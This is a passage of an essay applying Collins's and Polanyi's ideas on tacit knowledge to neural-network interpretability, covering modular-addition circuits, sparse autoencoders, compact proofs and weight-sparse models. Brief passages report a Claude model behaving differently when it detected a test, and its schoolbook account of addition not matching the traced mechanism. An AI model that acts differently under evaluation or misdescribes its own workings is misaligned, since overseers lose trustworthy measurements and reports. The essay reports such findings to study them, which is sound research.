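The grandmasters seem to have learned something from AlphaZero without anyone stating it. The puzzles arguably still made AlphaZero's knowledge explicit by Collins's standard, since a printed puzzle with its solution is a string. Schut and colleagues did rely on the ability of champions to generalise from a few positions, and a beginner would have learned little from the same twelve puzzles. But knowledge can be explicit even if few people can follow it, as with a proof in number theory.

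An explanation in words can be tested and found wrong. If somebody states that AlphaZero attacks with the bishop to provoke the pawn move, a researcher can look at positions where the pawn has already moved and see whether AlphaZero still attacks. A set of puzzles can't be tested for faithfulness in this way, because it contains no claim about why AlphaZero plays as it does. The grandmasters who studied them may have arrived at the same moves for different reasons. Teaching by example can therefore pass on a skill and leave it as tacit in the pupil as it was in the teacher.

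Examples can still be used to put a skill into words. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) gave a language model conversations in which novice and expert mathematics tutors responded to pupils' mistakes. The model wrote out steps for deciding how to respond. Novices who read these steps came closer to the experts' standard than novices who read steps drawn from interviews with expert tutors.

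This doesn't show that the experts follow the steps, even unconsciously. A rule can improve a novice's replies without being the rule experts use, just as a sentence can be enough to reconstruct an activation without describing it accurately. With AlphaZero, however, researchers could test a written rule against the mechanism by strengthening the concept's direction inside the network and checking whether AlphaZero's moves change as the rule predicts. Schut and colleagues have already done something similar for named chess themes, and found that strengthening a theme's direction could help AlphaZero solve puzzles on that theme.

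## Somatic tacit knowledge: skill that lies in the mechanism

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles picked up some of its skill from examples, which is also how people learn most physical skills. Even with a full description of how to balance, a beginner on a bicycle has to practise. Collins calls such skill somatic tacit knowledge, because it lies in the workings of a body or brain. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes him ranking its resistance to being made explicit as "medium", between relational tacit knowledge ("weak") and collective tacit knowledge ("strong").

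### The rider and the typist

Polanyi's formula for staying upright gives the radius of the turn, *r*, only up to a constant. For a rider moving at speed *v* and leaning at a small angle α (in radians), the constant is one over the strength of gravity, *g*:

*r* ≈ *v*² / (*g*α)

A rider travelling at 5 metres a second and tipping by 5 degrees should therefore steer along a curve with a radius of about 29 metres, or about 15 metres if tipping by 10 degrees. Anyone with a calculator can work this out, but not in time to steer by it, because the lean doubles about every fifth of a second if nobody corrects it. That rate is for a bicycle and rider whose centre of mass is a metre above the ground, which fall roughly like a broom balanced on its end.

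Collins mentions cycling on the Moon to show how much human experience depends on the bodies we happen to have. Gravity there is about a sixth as strong, so a rider's lean would take about half a second to double. In much weaker gravity, the rider would have time to work out each turn on paper. We can't use the formula on Earth because our nerves are too slow.

Typists who attend to the keys run into a similar limit and slow down. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* reports that Collins calls such constraints "somatic limits". In the *Chord skill* experiment, 32 people practised pressing combinations of keys, and afterwards 20 of them knew exactly which combinations they had practised. But knowing the combinations did not make people measurably faster. Participants said they often had to reconstruct a combination to write it down, which was probably too slow to help them perform. Their explicit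 knowledge seems to have come from the skill, not the other way round.

Philosophers disagree about whether skill also depends on knowing facts. The best-known evidence that it doesn't is the patient HM, who could not retain new facts after an operation but could still learn and improve motor skills. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* discusses his case and defends the view in its title. Collins doesn't need to settle the question, because a typist may know a great deal about typing as long as the finger movements don't depend on recalling that knowledge first.

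He thinks science can explicate somatic tacit knowledge because bodies are mechanisms. He holds that each human body and brain "is continuous with the animal and physical world", apart from our choices about what to do and how to do it. On this view, an ordinary chain of causes keeps a cyclist upright, and a physiologist could explain it or an engineer could build it into a machine.

### A skill without a body

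A trained network has no muscles or nerves, so what it has learned can at most be a counterpart of somatic tacit knowledge. Lowney (2026) argues in *The Rise of the Machine* that the resemblance is close. One of Lowney's examples is a brown belt in a martial art who tries for months to follow instructions before getting the power of the hips into a punch. Repetition and correction have adjusted many small movements, and neither the student nor the instructor could list the adjustments. Training a network also uses repetition and correction to adjust weights that nobody sets one by one. In both cases the performance depends on many small contributions that mean little on their own.

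Neural networks have no body, and this difference makes the word "somatic" fit them rather badly. Lowney, following Polanyi, holds that living things "dwell in" the clues they rely on and that machines only model this. A network's skill can also be duplicated within minutes by copying its file of weights, while a cyclist cannot hand over a sense of balance.

The skill is still hard to state for much the same reason. A mechanism produces the performance, and an outsider may be able to describe the mechanism, but the performer does not use that description to perform. A network's design also limits what it can do, roughly as a body limits a person. For example, the neurons in a standard block can add up their inputs and replace a negative total with zero, but they cannot directly multiply one input by another, so a network that needs a product has to get it some other way.

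According to Lowney, Collins thinks networks are explicable in principle because training one works like conditioning an animal, which Collins regards as a deterministic process, and because a network can run on an ordinary digital computer. Lowney disputes both reasons. Conditioning makes a response more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and a dog that has learned to sit may still chase a passing rabbit. And we could not tell from a complete physical description of a steam engine whether it was working or broken, because that depends on what steam engines are for.

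The dog is a weak analogy for a network with fixed weights, because the same input always gives the same probabilities. The steam engine is a better one. Any digital computer can supply a complete record of a network's arithmetic, but that record does not show that the network is adding or that its answer is right. A case where somebody has explained a learned skill would be a better reason for optimism.

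### A network that adds on a circle

In the standard case, reported in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For 50 + 80 = 130, the right answer is 17. The network was built like a language model but had a single layer and 512 neurons. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and soon memorised them, but failed on the rest. It began to get nearly all of the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training sums.

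Nobody had told the network how to do this. By studying the weights and activations, the researchers worked out the following method:

1. The network places each number on a circle. At frequency *k*, the number *a* gets the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the network represents the angle by its cosine and sine.
2. It combines the two numbers to get the cosine and sine of the angle for their sum, in line with identities such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
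3. It gives every possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is right.
4. It does all this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), adds up the scores, and picks the answer with the highest total.

In the sum 50 + 80 at frequency 14, 50 sits at 22/113 of a turn, or 70.1°, because 14 × 50 = 700 is 22 more than a multiple of 113. By the same calculation, 80 sits at 328.1°. The angles add up to 398.2°, which is a full turn plus 38.2°, the angle for 17. The identity in step 2 gives the same result, since 0.34 × 0.85 − 0.94 × (−0.53) ≈ 0.79, which is the cosine of 38.2°.

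One frequency would not be enough, because some wrong answers lie very close to the right one on the circle. At frequency 14, the number 25 is a neighbour of 17 and scores almost as well. The other frequencies arrange the numbers differently and pull the two apart:

| Frequency | Score for 17 (right) | Score for 25 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
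| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 |

(The real network gives the five frequencies somewhat different weight, which this table ignores.)

Part of the evidence for this reading is how well it fits the network. Only six of 56 possible frequencies had any real strength in the network's first representation of the numbers, and later parts of the network used five of those. The weights from the neurons to the answers consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along those directions, the predicted waves explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations.

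Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network. Its error rose sharply when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the output, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except the five. When they deleted the ten directions from the activations, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. These results are hard to explain unless the network was using the circles.

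Lowney argues that a high-level description never quite fits the low-level process beneath it. In this network we can measure the misfit. A simple combination of waves at one frequency closely matched 433 of the 512 neurons, and replacing those neurons with the formula raised the error by only 3% without losing any correct answers. The other 79 matched less well. But the part of the final scores that the explanation left out seems mostly to have hurt performance, since the network did better without it.

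The explanation also let the researchers track the five frequencies through training. They found that the circular method began to form after about 1,400 passes, although performance on unseen sums stayed poor until about 9,400. Anyone who watched only the answers would have thought that the network learned suddenly, much as an instructor might think the brown belt did.

### Clocks, pizzas and logarithms

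Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) soon found that a slightly different network seemed to add differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, they gave the name "Clock" to the method Nanda and colleagues described, and trained networks to add modulo 59. In some of these networks, they fixed the attention, which moves information between tokens, instead of letting the network learn it. The networks with fixed attention seemed to average the two points on the circle, which gives a point inside it, and to work out which slice of the "pizza" that point was in.

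The Pizza method has a weakness. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, so their average is the centre. The average of 2 and 8 is the centre too, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The method therefore predicts that the score for the right answer will shrink as the two numbers get further apart on the circle, by the factor

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|

When Zhong and colleagues reduced such a network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to zero at particular distances, as the method predicts. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. The intact network avoided most of these errors by using several circles, because numbers opposite each other on one circle may not be opposite on another.

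Later work suggests that the two sorts of network differ much less than this. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proposed that such networks all approximate one general method, related to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders when divided by several different numbers. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) then compared hundreds of trained networks and re-examined the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. Both kinds had the same pizza-like disc in their first layer. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

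The correction leaves much of the original explanation intact, including the circles and the use of several frequencies. It changes the account of the middle step, where the network combines the two numbers. McCracken and colleagues found that each first-layer neuron's input is close to one wave in *a* plus another in *b*, with no multiplication. Nanda and colleagues had fitted their formulas to the neurons' outputs, after the function that sets negative numbers to zero. Applying that function to a sum of waves produces something partly like a product, so the two descriptions are probably more compatible than they sound. Even so, more than two years after the original explanation, researchers were still revising their account of a central step in one of the field's best-understood networks.

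Circles appear in other designs too. According to *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image generator that learned to produce a picture of the sum also relied on trigonometric identities.

Networks that multiply modulo a prime number looked much less tractable, because they seemed to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the trouble to the researchers' choice of mathematics. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

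3¹ = 3, 3² = 2, 3³ = 6, 3⁴ = 4, 3⁵ = 5, 3⁶ = 1

To multiply 2 by 6, we can add their exponents, 2 + 3 = 5, and look up 3⁵, which is 5. That is correct, since 12 leaves a remainder of 5. Once researchers arrange the numbers by exponent instead of by size, only a few frequencies remain and the network turns out to be adding on a circle again. The skill had seemed to resist description, and it needed only a better notation. This supports Collins's optimism, at least for small networks that do one well-defined task. (Some computations may have no short description in any notation.)

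### How Claude gets to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to add as a by-product of predicting text. Lindsey and colleagues traced, feature by feature, the two parallel paths it uses to compute 36 + 59. On the approximate path, a feature for adding something near 57 feeds one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds one for a sum near 92. On the exact path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a "lookup table" feature, which strengthens a feature for sums ending in 5. Only one of any ten consecutive numbers ends in 5, so the estimate only has to be within about five of the true sum, and 92 is close enough to give 95.

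The same lookup feature is active in texts that do not look like arithmetic. One was a table of astronomical measurements, where an interval began at minute 6 and earlier intervals had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. Another was a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the model changed the year to 1998. In Davies's terms, the feature looks like a causal common factor, since the model uses this one component for many different prompts.

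The model gave its schoolbook account of carrying the 1 in reply to a follow-up question. Lindsey and colleagues traced that conversation to check whether the model had used the school method there and the parallel paths only for bare sums. They found the same features behind its answer to the sum as in the bare case. Both methods use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5, but nothing in the traced circuit carries a 1 to the tens, which come from the estimate.

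The people in the *Chord skill* experiment could often say what their fingers did because they could reconstruct it from their own performance. Claude's account of how it adds seems to have a different origin. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned it by imitating explanations people had written. If so, the account would describe how people say they add, whatever method the model used.

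An outsider can explain a skill better than its performer can, whether the performer is a person or a neural network. Typists who watch their fingers type worse, but researchers can also record a network's activations without altering its computation, because the researchers, not the network, are paying attention. Polanyi's concern that we lose the clues a skill relies on when we turn to look at them is therefore less serious for researchers studying a network than for people studying themselves.

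If someone pasted the researchers' account into Claude's prompt, the model could describe its method correctly, but it would not use the description when adding, which would still depend on the same weights. A cyclist who has read Polanyi's explanation of balancing is in a similar position. However, engineers could use the description to change Claude's weights directly, whereas nobody can directly change the mechanism behind a cyclist's skill in this way.

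### Whether the explanation passes on the skill

Memorising the bicycle formula does not make anyone a better cyclist, but people can use Claude's method of addition. To add 47 and 38, you can guess that the answer is in the eighties, notice that 7 + 8 ends in 5, and say 85. People can also use the circle method, but they would need a table of cosines to do what ordinary addition and subtraction do quickly. The quality of an explanation seems to have little to do with whether a reader gains a useful skill, a useless one or none at all.

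Someone can understand a skill without being able to exercise it. A physicist who has never learned to ride a bicycle can explain why it falls over, and can predict that it would fall more slowly on the Moon. The explanations of modular addition are useful in the same way, and don't require anyone to add as the network does. A reader of *The Clock and the Pizza* can predict which sums a one-circle network will have trouble with, and Nanda and colleagues could see a skill forming before it appeared in the network's answers.

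Lowney would say that such a reader still has only knowledge *that*, and that knowing *how* cannot in principle be completely captured in this form. That may be true of cycling. But an investigator who wants to predict or change what a network does loses very little by accepting this, because an articulation has to be faithful and usable, and performing the skill is only one possible use.

The explanation of Claude's addition leaves out an important part of the skill. Someone who memorised both paths could add 36 to 1959, but would not know from them that a volume number in a bibliography calls for addition. The model has to recognise that a journal reference, a table of measurements or a column of costs calls for a sum, and find the right numbers to add, before either path can begin. Lindsey and colleagues leave to future work how it does this across such different texts.

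## When a correct description is too long or not unique

One page is enough to describe how the small network adds on a circle, but most of what a large network has learned will not fit on a page, even if researchers have the right concepts and flawless tools. A correct description can be too long for anyone to use. A network may also have several descriptions that pass every available test but contradict each other about what happens inside it.

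### How short a description can be

A description can be shorter than the thing it describes only if the thing is regular in some way. The small network learned a table of 12,769 sums. Storing the answers one by one takes about 11 kilobytes, but the rule "add the two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113" reproduces the whole table in one line. A network could still have memorised a table of random answers, but a full description of what it had learned would almost certainly need the 11 kilobytes.

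There are 1,048,576 strings of 20 ones and zeros, but only 1,023 strings of nine or fewer. Even if every short string described a different long one, fewer than one long string in a thousand would have a description less than half its length.

Most of what a language model learns falls somewhere between the regularity of addition and the irregularity of a random table. A rule covers the past tense of most English verbs, but "went" and "bought" need separate entries, and nothing about the word "France" implies "Paris". A complete description of what a model knows about geography would be as long as a gazetteer, but this is not a problem because people look up one entry at a time. Length is a more serious problem when a single answer depends on thousands of entries at once. The Principle of Explanatory Optimism leaves this problem out because it allows readers unlimited time.

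### A bag of heuristics

The rules of arithmetic are simple enough for schoolchildren to learn, so a model's method for it might have a short description. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how four language models, mainly Meta's open model Llama 3 8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". It used activation patching between different arithmetic prompts to find which components mattered. For each of the four basic operations, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers accounted for most of the computation that produced the answer.

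Most of these 3,200 neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range more probable. No single neuron determines the answer, but their effects add up. Suppose one neuron makes numbers from 150 to 180 more probable, another does the same for numbers ending in 8, and a third for numbers from 140 to 160. Only 158 is made more probable by all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", because the model seems to combine many narrow rules in no particular order.

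To test the idea, they switched off all the neurons that followed one type of rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on the sums that the rule applied to, and by less on other sums. The model still got many of the affected sums right because other heuristics supported the same answers.

The schoolbook rule for subtraction is short and predicts Llama 3's correct answers, but it can't predict the mistakes. A list of the types of heuristic can't predict them either. On average, the problems that the model got wrong matched more heuristic neurons than the problems it got right. The neurons tended to promote the right answer slightly less strongly in the failures, which researchers could find out only by measuring them. A few sentences can convey roughly how Llama 3 subtracts, but predicting which subtractions it will get wrong may require something close to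 the full list of neurons and their strengths.

A shorter description may exist in other terms. Nikankin and colleagues looked for patterns that people would recognise, and 9% of the important neurons fitted none of their categories. Multiplication modulo a prime looked complicated until researchers arranged the numbers by exponent. Nikankin and colleagues also note that Llama 3 reads each number up to 1,000 as a single token, so models that read one digit at a time might do arithmetic differently.

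### What the features leave out

Sparse autoencoders shorten the description of an activation by leaving some of it out. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this remainder, which is the autoencoder's error. A linear formula applied to the original activation could predict about half of the error, and more than 90% of its size. The error is therefore evidently not pure noise, and has structure that the features miss and a full description would need to include. Larger autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same passages as smaller ones, which suggests that a longer list of features would not be enough to capture this structure.

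Errors that look tolerable in one layer can add up over many. Barez and colleagues describe a test of the kind of replacement network that researchers used for the Dallas circuit. In an 18-layer model, the replacement's output was used in place of the original blocks' output in every layer, with no error nodes to correct it. The most probable next token matched the original model's on only about half of the prompts.

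### Shorter proofs and weaker guarantees

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much is lost when an explanation is incomplete. Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it performs well without trying every input. They therefore measured understanding by how short a proof it allows and how close the proof's guaranteed accuracy is to the network's real accuracy.

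Each of 151 small networks learned to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest, with an average accuracy of 99.9%. Each network has a single attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower integer and then copies what it attends to. Given 12, 40, 41 and 7, the head gives about 77% of its attention to 41 and nearly all the rest to 40, so the network outputs 41.

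The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million possible inputs and requires no understanding. A much shorter one uses the fact that networks of this design blend their inputs in a predictable way. If such a network gets certain simple sequences right, each containing at most three different numbers, it must also get the more varied ones right. The shortest proofs use the whole explanation and check the attention and the copying largely separately.

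| What the proof checks | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed | Quantities left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% | About 1 billion |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95% | About 16,000 |
| Attention and copying, largely separately | About 2 million | 70% | About 8,000 |

The unexplained quantities are the numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behaviour fully, after granting everything the proof assumes about its structure. As the researchers explained more of the network, the proofs got shorter, but their guarantees got weaker.

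The guarantee weakens because a proof must cover the worst case for anything left unexamined. Suppose a hundred parts of a network each raise or lower a score by 1, and nobody has explained which parts do which. If the directions are effectively random, the total shift will usually be around 10, but a proof must allow for 100. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the network's matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the guarantee became worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. If so, there may be no short proof that a reliable network is reliable.

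The method also tests how faithful an explanation is. Proofs of similar length generally gave higher guarantees for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for judging mechanistic explanations because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. But a proof needs a formal definition of success, which is easy to write for "output the largest number" but not for "give honest advice".

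### One network, many explanations

Even a short list of features may not be the only possible one. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Those trained on one block of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a list of features is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be taken as a complete list of the features the model really uses. According to Barez and colleagues, common features with clear meanings tend to recur, while rare ones vary widely.

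A small example shows how two lists can fit equally well. Take four directions of length 1:

*a* = (1, 0, 0), *b* = (0, 1, 0), *c* = (0.5, 0.5, 0.71), *d* = (0.5, 0.5, −0.71)

The activation (1, 1, 0) equals both *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*. Both descriptions use two features at the same strength, so training an autoencoder does not favor either one. If *a* stands for "France" and *c* for "tourism", the two descriptions will give a reader different ideas of what the network represents.

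The number of features is also partly the researcher's choice. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a single feature for the word "bank" might split into one for investment banks and another for river banks when researchers train a larger autoencoder. We can't tell from either autoencoder's features how many concepts of a bank the network has.

Circuits have the same problem. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check separately whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true, and accept either result. These methods always give the same answers but use different intermediate steps.

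The network was small enough for the researchers to search exhaustively. They found 85 different circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of about 536 interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total. An interpretation matches every neuron in the circuit to a logical step that its activations consistently fit. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where swapping an intermediate value had exactly the effect it would have in the algorithm. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm.

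XOR has only four possible inputs, so an interpretation has few chances to fail, which may partly explain why so many fit. Consistent with this, training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of interpretations, up to about four functions. But larger networks had far more interpretations, with the median rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. In a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

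Choosing the simplest explanation does not settle which one to accept. Méloux and colleagues ask whether we should reject a completely different one just because it involves one more neuron. They think stricter tests would help, such as requiring an explanation to justify everything it leaves out. After all, a circuit that computes XOR in isolation might contribute little in the full network.

### When the mapping does the work

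Explaining a network as running an algorithm requires a mapping that says which activations correspond to which steps of the algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if this mapping can be as complicated as we like, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network that performs the task.

One important assumption is that the network never loses information about its input, so different inputs always produce different activations. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then identify the input from the activation, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and produce a new activation that makes the network give the required answer. Because the mapping itself carries out the algorithm, the match gives no evidence about the network's own method.

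Sutter and colleagues then trained such mappings. A model that reads "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm records whether the repeated name came first or second in the pair, and answers with the other name. The researchers transferred this record between prompts and counted how often the model's answer changed as the algorithm predicted. With an eight-layer network as the mapping, the algorithm matched a model with 410 million weights almost perfectly at every stage of training, even when the model's weights were still random. It also matched smaller models that never learned the task.

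One response is to allow only simple mappings, such as linear ones. Linear mappings came close to a perfect match only when the 410-million-weight model was fully trained, so they distinguished a model that could do the task from one that could not. But there is good evidence that networks represent some information non-linearly, and a linear mapping would miss it. Researchers who allow more powerful mappings may find that information, or only what the mapping has added.

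Counting the mapping as part of the explanation would help. An algorithm that fits on one line is not a short explanation if it takes an eight-layer network to connect it to the activations. In the experiment, mappings of one or two layers were eventually enough as the model trained, whereas the untrained model needed more elaborate ones. Counting the mapping doesn't tell us how much extra length is worth accepting for a better match. Researchers had a similar debate about the complexity of probes, and Sutter and colleagues say nobody resolved it.

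### Coarser descriptions and automatic readers

Some disagreements between explanations disappear in a coarser description. For example, two autoencoders may learn different directions within the same plane. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that autoencoders with different features can still reproducibly cover the same regions of activation space. It also cites circuits that kept roughly the same algorithm while their components changed. The paper recommends treating the level of description as a hypothesis to test. In modular addition, for instance, networks that seemed to use different methods turned out to share a more general one.

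Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, favour a much coarser description. They argue that researchers can measure everything about a neural network, so the difficulty is its complexity rather than its opacity. A theory should therefore leave out most of the detail, since a full description would be as big as the thing it describes. They hope to predict overall statistics of networks and their training, as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Even if they succeed completely, we might still not know what a particular model has learned.

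Another way to handle a description that is too long for people to read is to have machines read it. Language models already write descriptions of features. In the standard procedure that Barez and colleagues describe, a second model uses each description to predict how active the feature will be on new texts, and the description scores well if the predictions match the feature's actual activity. Software can do this for every feature in an autoencoder with 131,000 features.

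People then have to decide how far to trust the results. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts check a random sample, for instance 5%. For 131,000 features, that is 6,550 descriptions, or nearly 14 working weeks at five minutes each. The sample would give a good estimate of the overall error rate but would probably miss any particular wrong description, even an important one. Automation also doesn't make the descriptions unique, since an autoencoder trained from a different random start would have another 131,000 features to describe.

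### Training networks to be legible

Researchers can train a network that is easier to describe instead of looking for a better description of an existing one. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of a language model's weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero, so each neuron received input from only a few others.

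On a set of simple tasks, the circuits in weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. The circuits could do the tasks without the rest of the network, and removing them severely damaged the network's performance. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that even single weights in these models often have an explanation, far more often than in ordinary models.

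Barez and colleagues report that, for a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes its circuits simpler but its performance worse. Larger models offer a better trade-off, but training them this way takes much more computation than usual. It is also still hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a small fraction of the 8 billion weights in Llama 3 8B.

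Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary model, using linear maps to translate between the two models' activations. Researchers could then study the sparse model to learn about the ordinary one. But this brings back the problem with replacement networks, because the two models may compute the same output in different ways.

An earlier attempt to design a legible network failed in another way, by moving some of the illegible information to a less obvious place instead of removing it. The design made the neurons in a layer compete, so that a few strong ones suppressed the others. The strong neurons became easier to interpret, but the weak ones still carried mixtures of concepts, and a later step that rescales activations could amplify them again.

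Training can also make features less ambiguous. Barez and colleagues describe work that trains a language model together with its autoencoder and pushes the feature directions towards right angles with one another. This discourages overlaps like the one between *a* and *c*, so an activation is more likely to have only one description.

### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

By late 2026, researchers disagreed openly about whether to aim for complete explanations. Barez and colleagues trace the "ambitious" programme to a 2025 essay by Leo Gao, who also led the work on weight-sparse transformers. The programme aims to reverse-engineer networks fully, because a partial explanation can't rule out a dangerous mechanism in the unexplained part. Gao accepts that current tools are far from achieving this. The plan is to start with loose measures of success and tighten them as methods improve,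 until researchers can show that a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour.

The "pragmatic" programme, which Neel Nanda and colleagues set out in the same year, does not require completeness. Its supporters choose tasks that they can test on today's models and that seem likely to help make future models safe. They use whatever methods work, including ones that never look inside the model. Barez and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when it detected signs of a test. Researchers used a direction in the activations to suppress this evaluation awareness and observed how the model behaved without it, which did not require a full account of how the model recognised tests.

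The experiments on length suggest that the ambitious goal would take a great deal of work for ordinary networks. If a model subtracts with thousands of small rules, a complete account of what it does may be far too long for anyone to check. Researchers could instead try to prove that the undescribed part can do no harm, but Gross and colleagues found this difficult even in a tiny network. A guarantee of 70% accuracy allows failure on up to 30% of inputs, and a hidden trigger may need only one. Training models that have shorter descriptions is probably a better answer, although nobody has yet done this at the scale of the models people use.

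Pragmatists avoid this difficulty by claiming less. A steering direction that works is useful even if the rest of the network remains unexplained, and even if another direction would have worked as well. But their successes provide little evidence about mechanisms they have not found.

Non-uniqueness need not be a problem if the competing explanations agree about what the network will do. Méloux and colleagues draw a comparison with classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Explanations of a network, however, may agree on every input tested so far and disagree on others. Researchers can check for such disagreement in an XOR network by testing all four inputs, but they cannot test every prompt that a language model accepts.

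## Collective tacit knowledge: competence that depends on a community

Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch distinguished mimeomorphic actions, in which repeating the movement repeats the act, from polimorphic actions, in which people have to vary the movement to suit the occasion. Collins and Thorne give a soldier's salute as an example of the first and a greeting as an example of the second. A hug suits an old friend but not a bank clerk, and someone who greeted everybody in the same way would sometimes seem hostile, mad or foreign.

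Collins thinks that polimorphic actions depend on collective tacit knowledge, which "the individual can acquire only by being embedded in society". Taber (2013) quotes this definition in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a critical review of Collins's 2010 book. One of the book's examples is walking in a crowd. How close you can get to a stranger without seeming rude varies between societies and changes over time, and nobody has written down the rules.

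Most skills include some knowledge of this kind. Collins says machines can do much of a master baker's work, but they can't judge when a loaf is too imperfect to accept. In another of his examples, a martial artist could win a bout by clubbing the opponent, but that would break standards the sport's community shares. A physiologist might explain what every muscle does in a punch without mentioning those standards.

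Collins says that nobody can make collective tacit knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee". He compares the social to gravity in Newton's time, when its effects were obvious but nobody could say what it was. He uses the social to explain other things without trying to explain the social itself.

Taber doubts that this knowledge belongs to society. Collins treats a society as a network of brains linked by speech, and individuals as parasites on the network's knowledge. Taber objects that all the knowledge is in individual minds, because a society has no source of knowledge except its members, who can share what they know only through imperfect signals that others must interpret. Taber adds that if people can detect the cues that make an action appropriate, it should be possible in principle to write the cues down and program a machine with them.

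If Taber is right, a neural network could contain whatever a competent member of society has learned, and an investigator could hope to find it there. On Collins's view, part of that competence lies outside the network.

### Learning a group's ways from its writing

People acquire collective tacit knowledge through socialisation. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) divides this process into three stages. Small children learn their native language and a basic moral code in the family. They learn more specialised skills at school, and may later join a group of experts through higher education or work. A language model instead learns from the internet, and its developers then adjust it to fit accepted ethics, which Collins calls retrospective socialisation.

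Collins holds that someone thoroughly immersed in a group's talk can become indistinguishable from a member, at least in conversation, without doing what the group does. Baum (2020) reports in *Deep Learning and the Sociology of Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* that gravitational-wave physicists who questioned Collins could not tell him from a physicist. So he can't object simply that a model learns from language alone. His objection has to be that models get the wrong language, in no particular order, and miss the conversations in which small groups of experts decide what to believe.

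Baum was reviewing an earlier book in which Collins argued that deep learning could not master human language unless the AI took part in society. One of the book's examples was Google Translate, which translated the cricketing phrase "I field at short leg" into French and back as "I plant with short leg". Baum suspected that advanced AI would need relatively little social interaction, and the fluency of today's models supports him. Collins and Thorne accept that the models are fluent and even call their success a triumph of the sociology of knowledge, because the models learn from what societies have written. They now look for the difference between models and people at the frontier of science, where experts have talked a good deal but published little.

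### How physicists dismissed a paper

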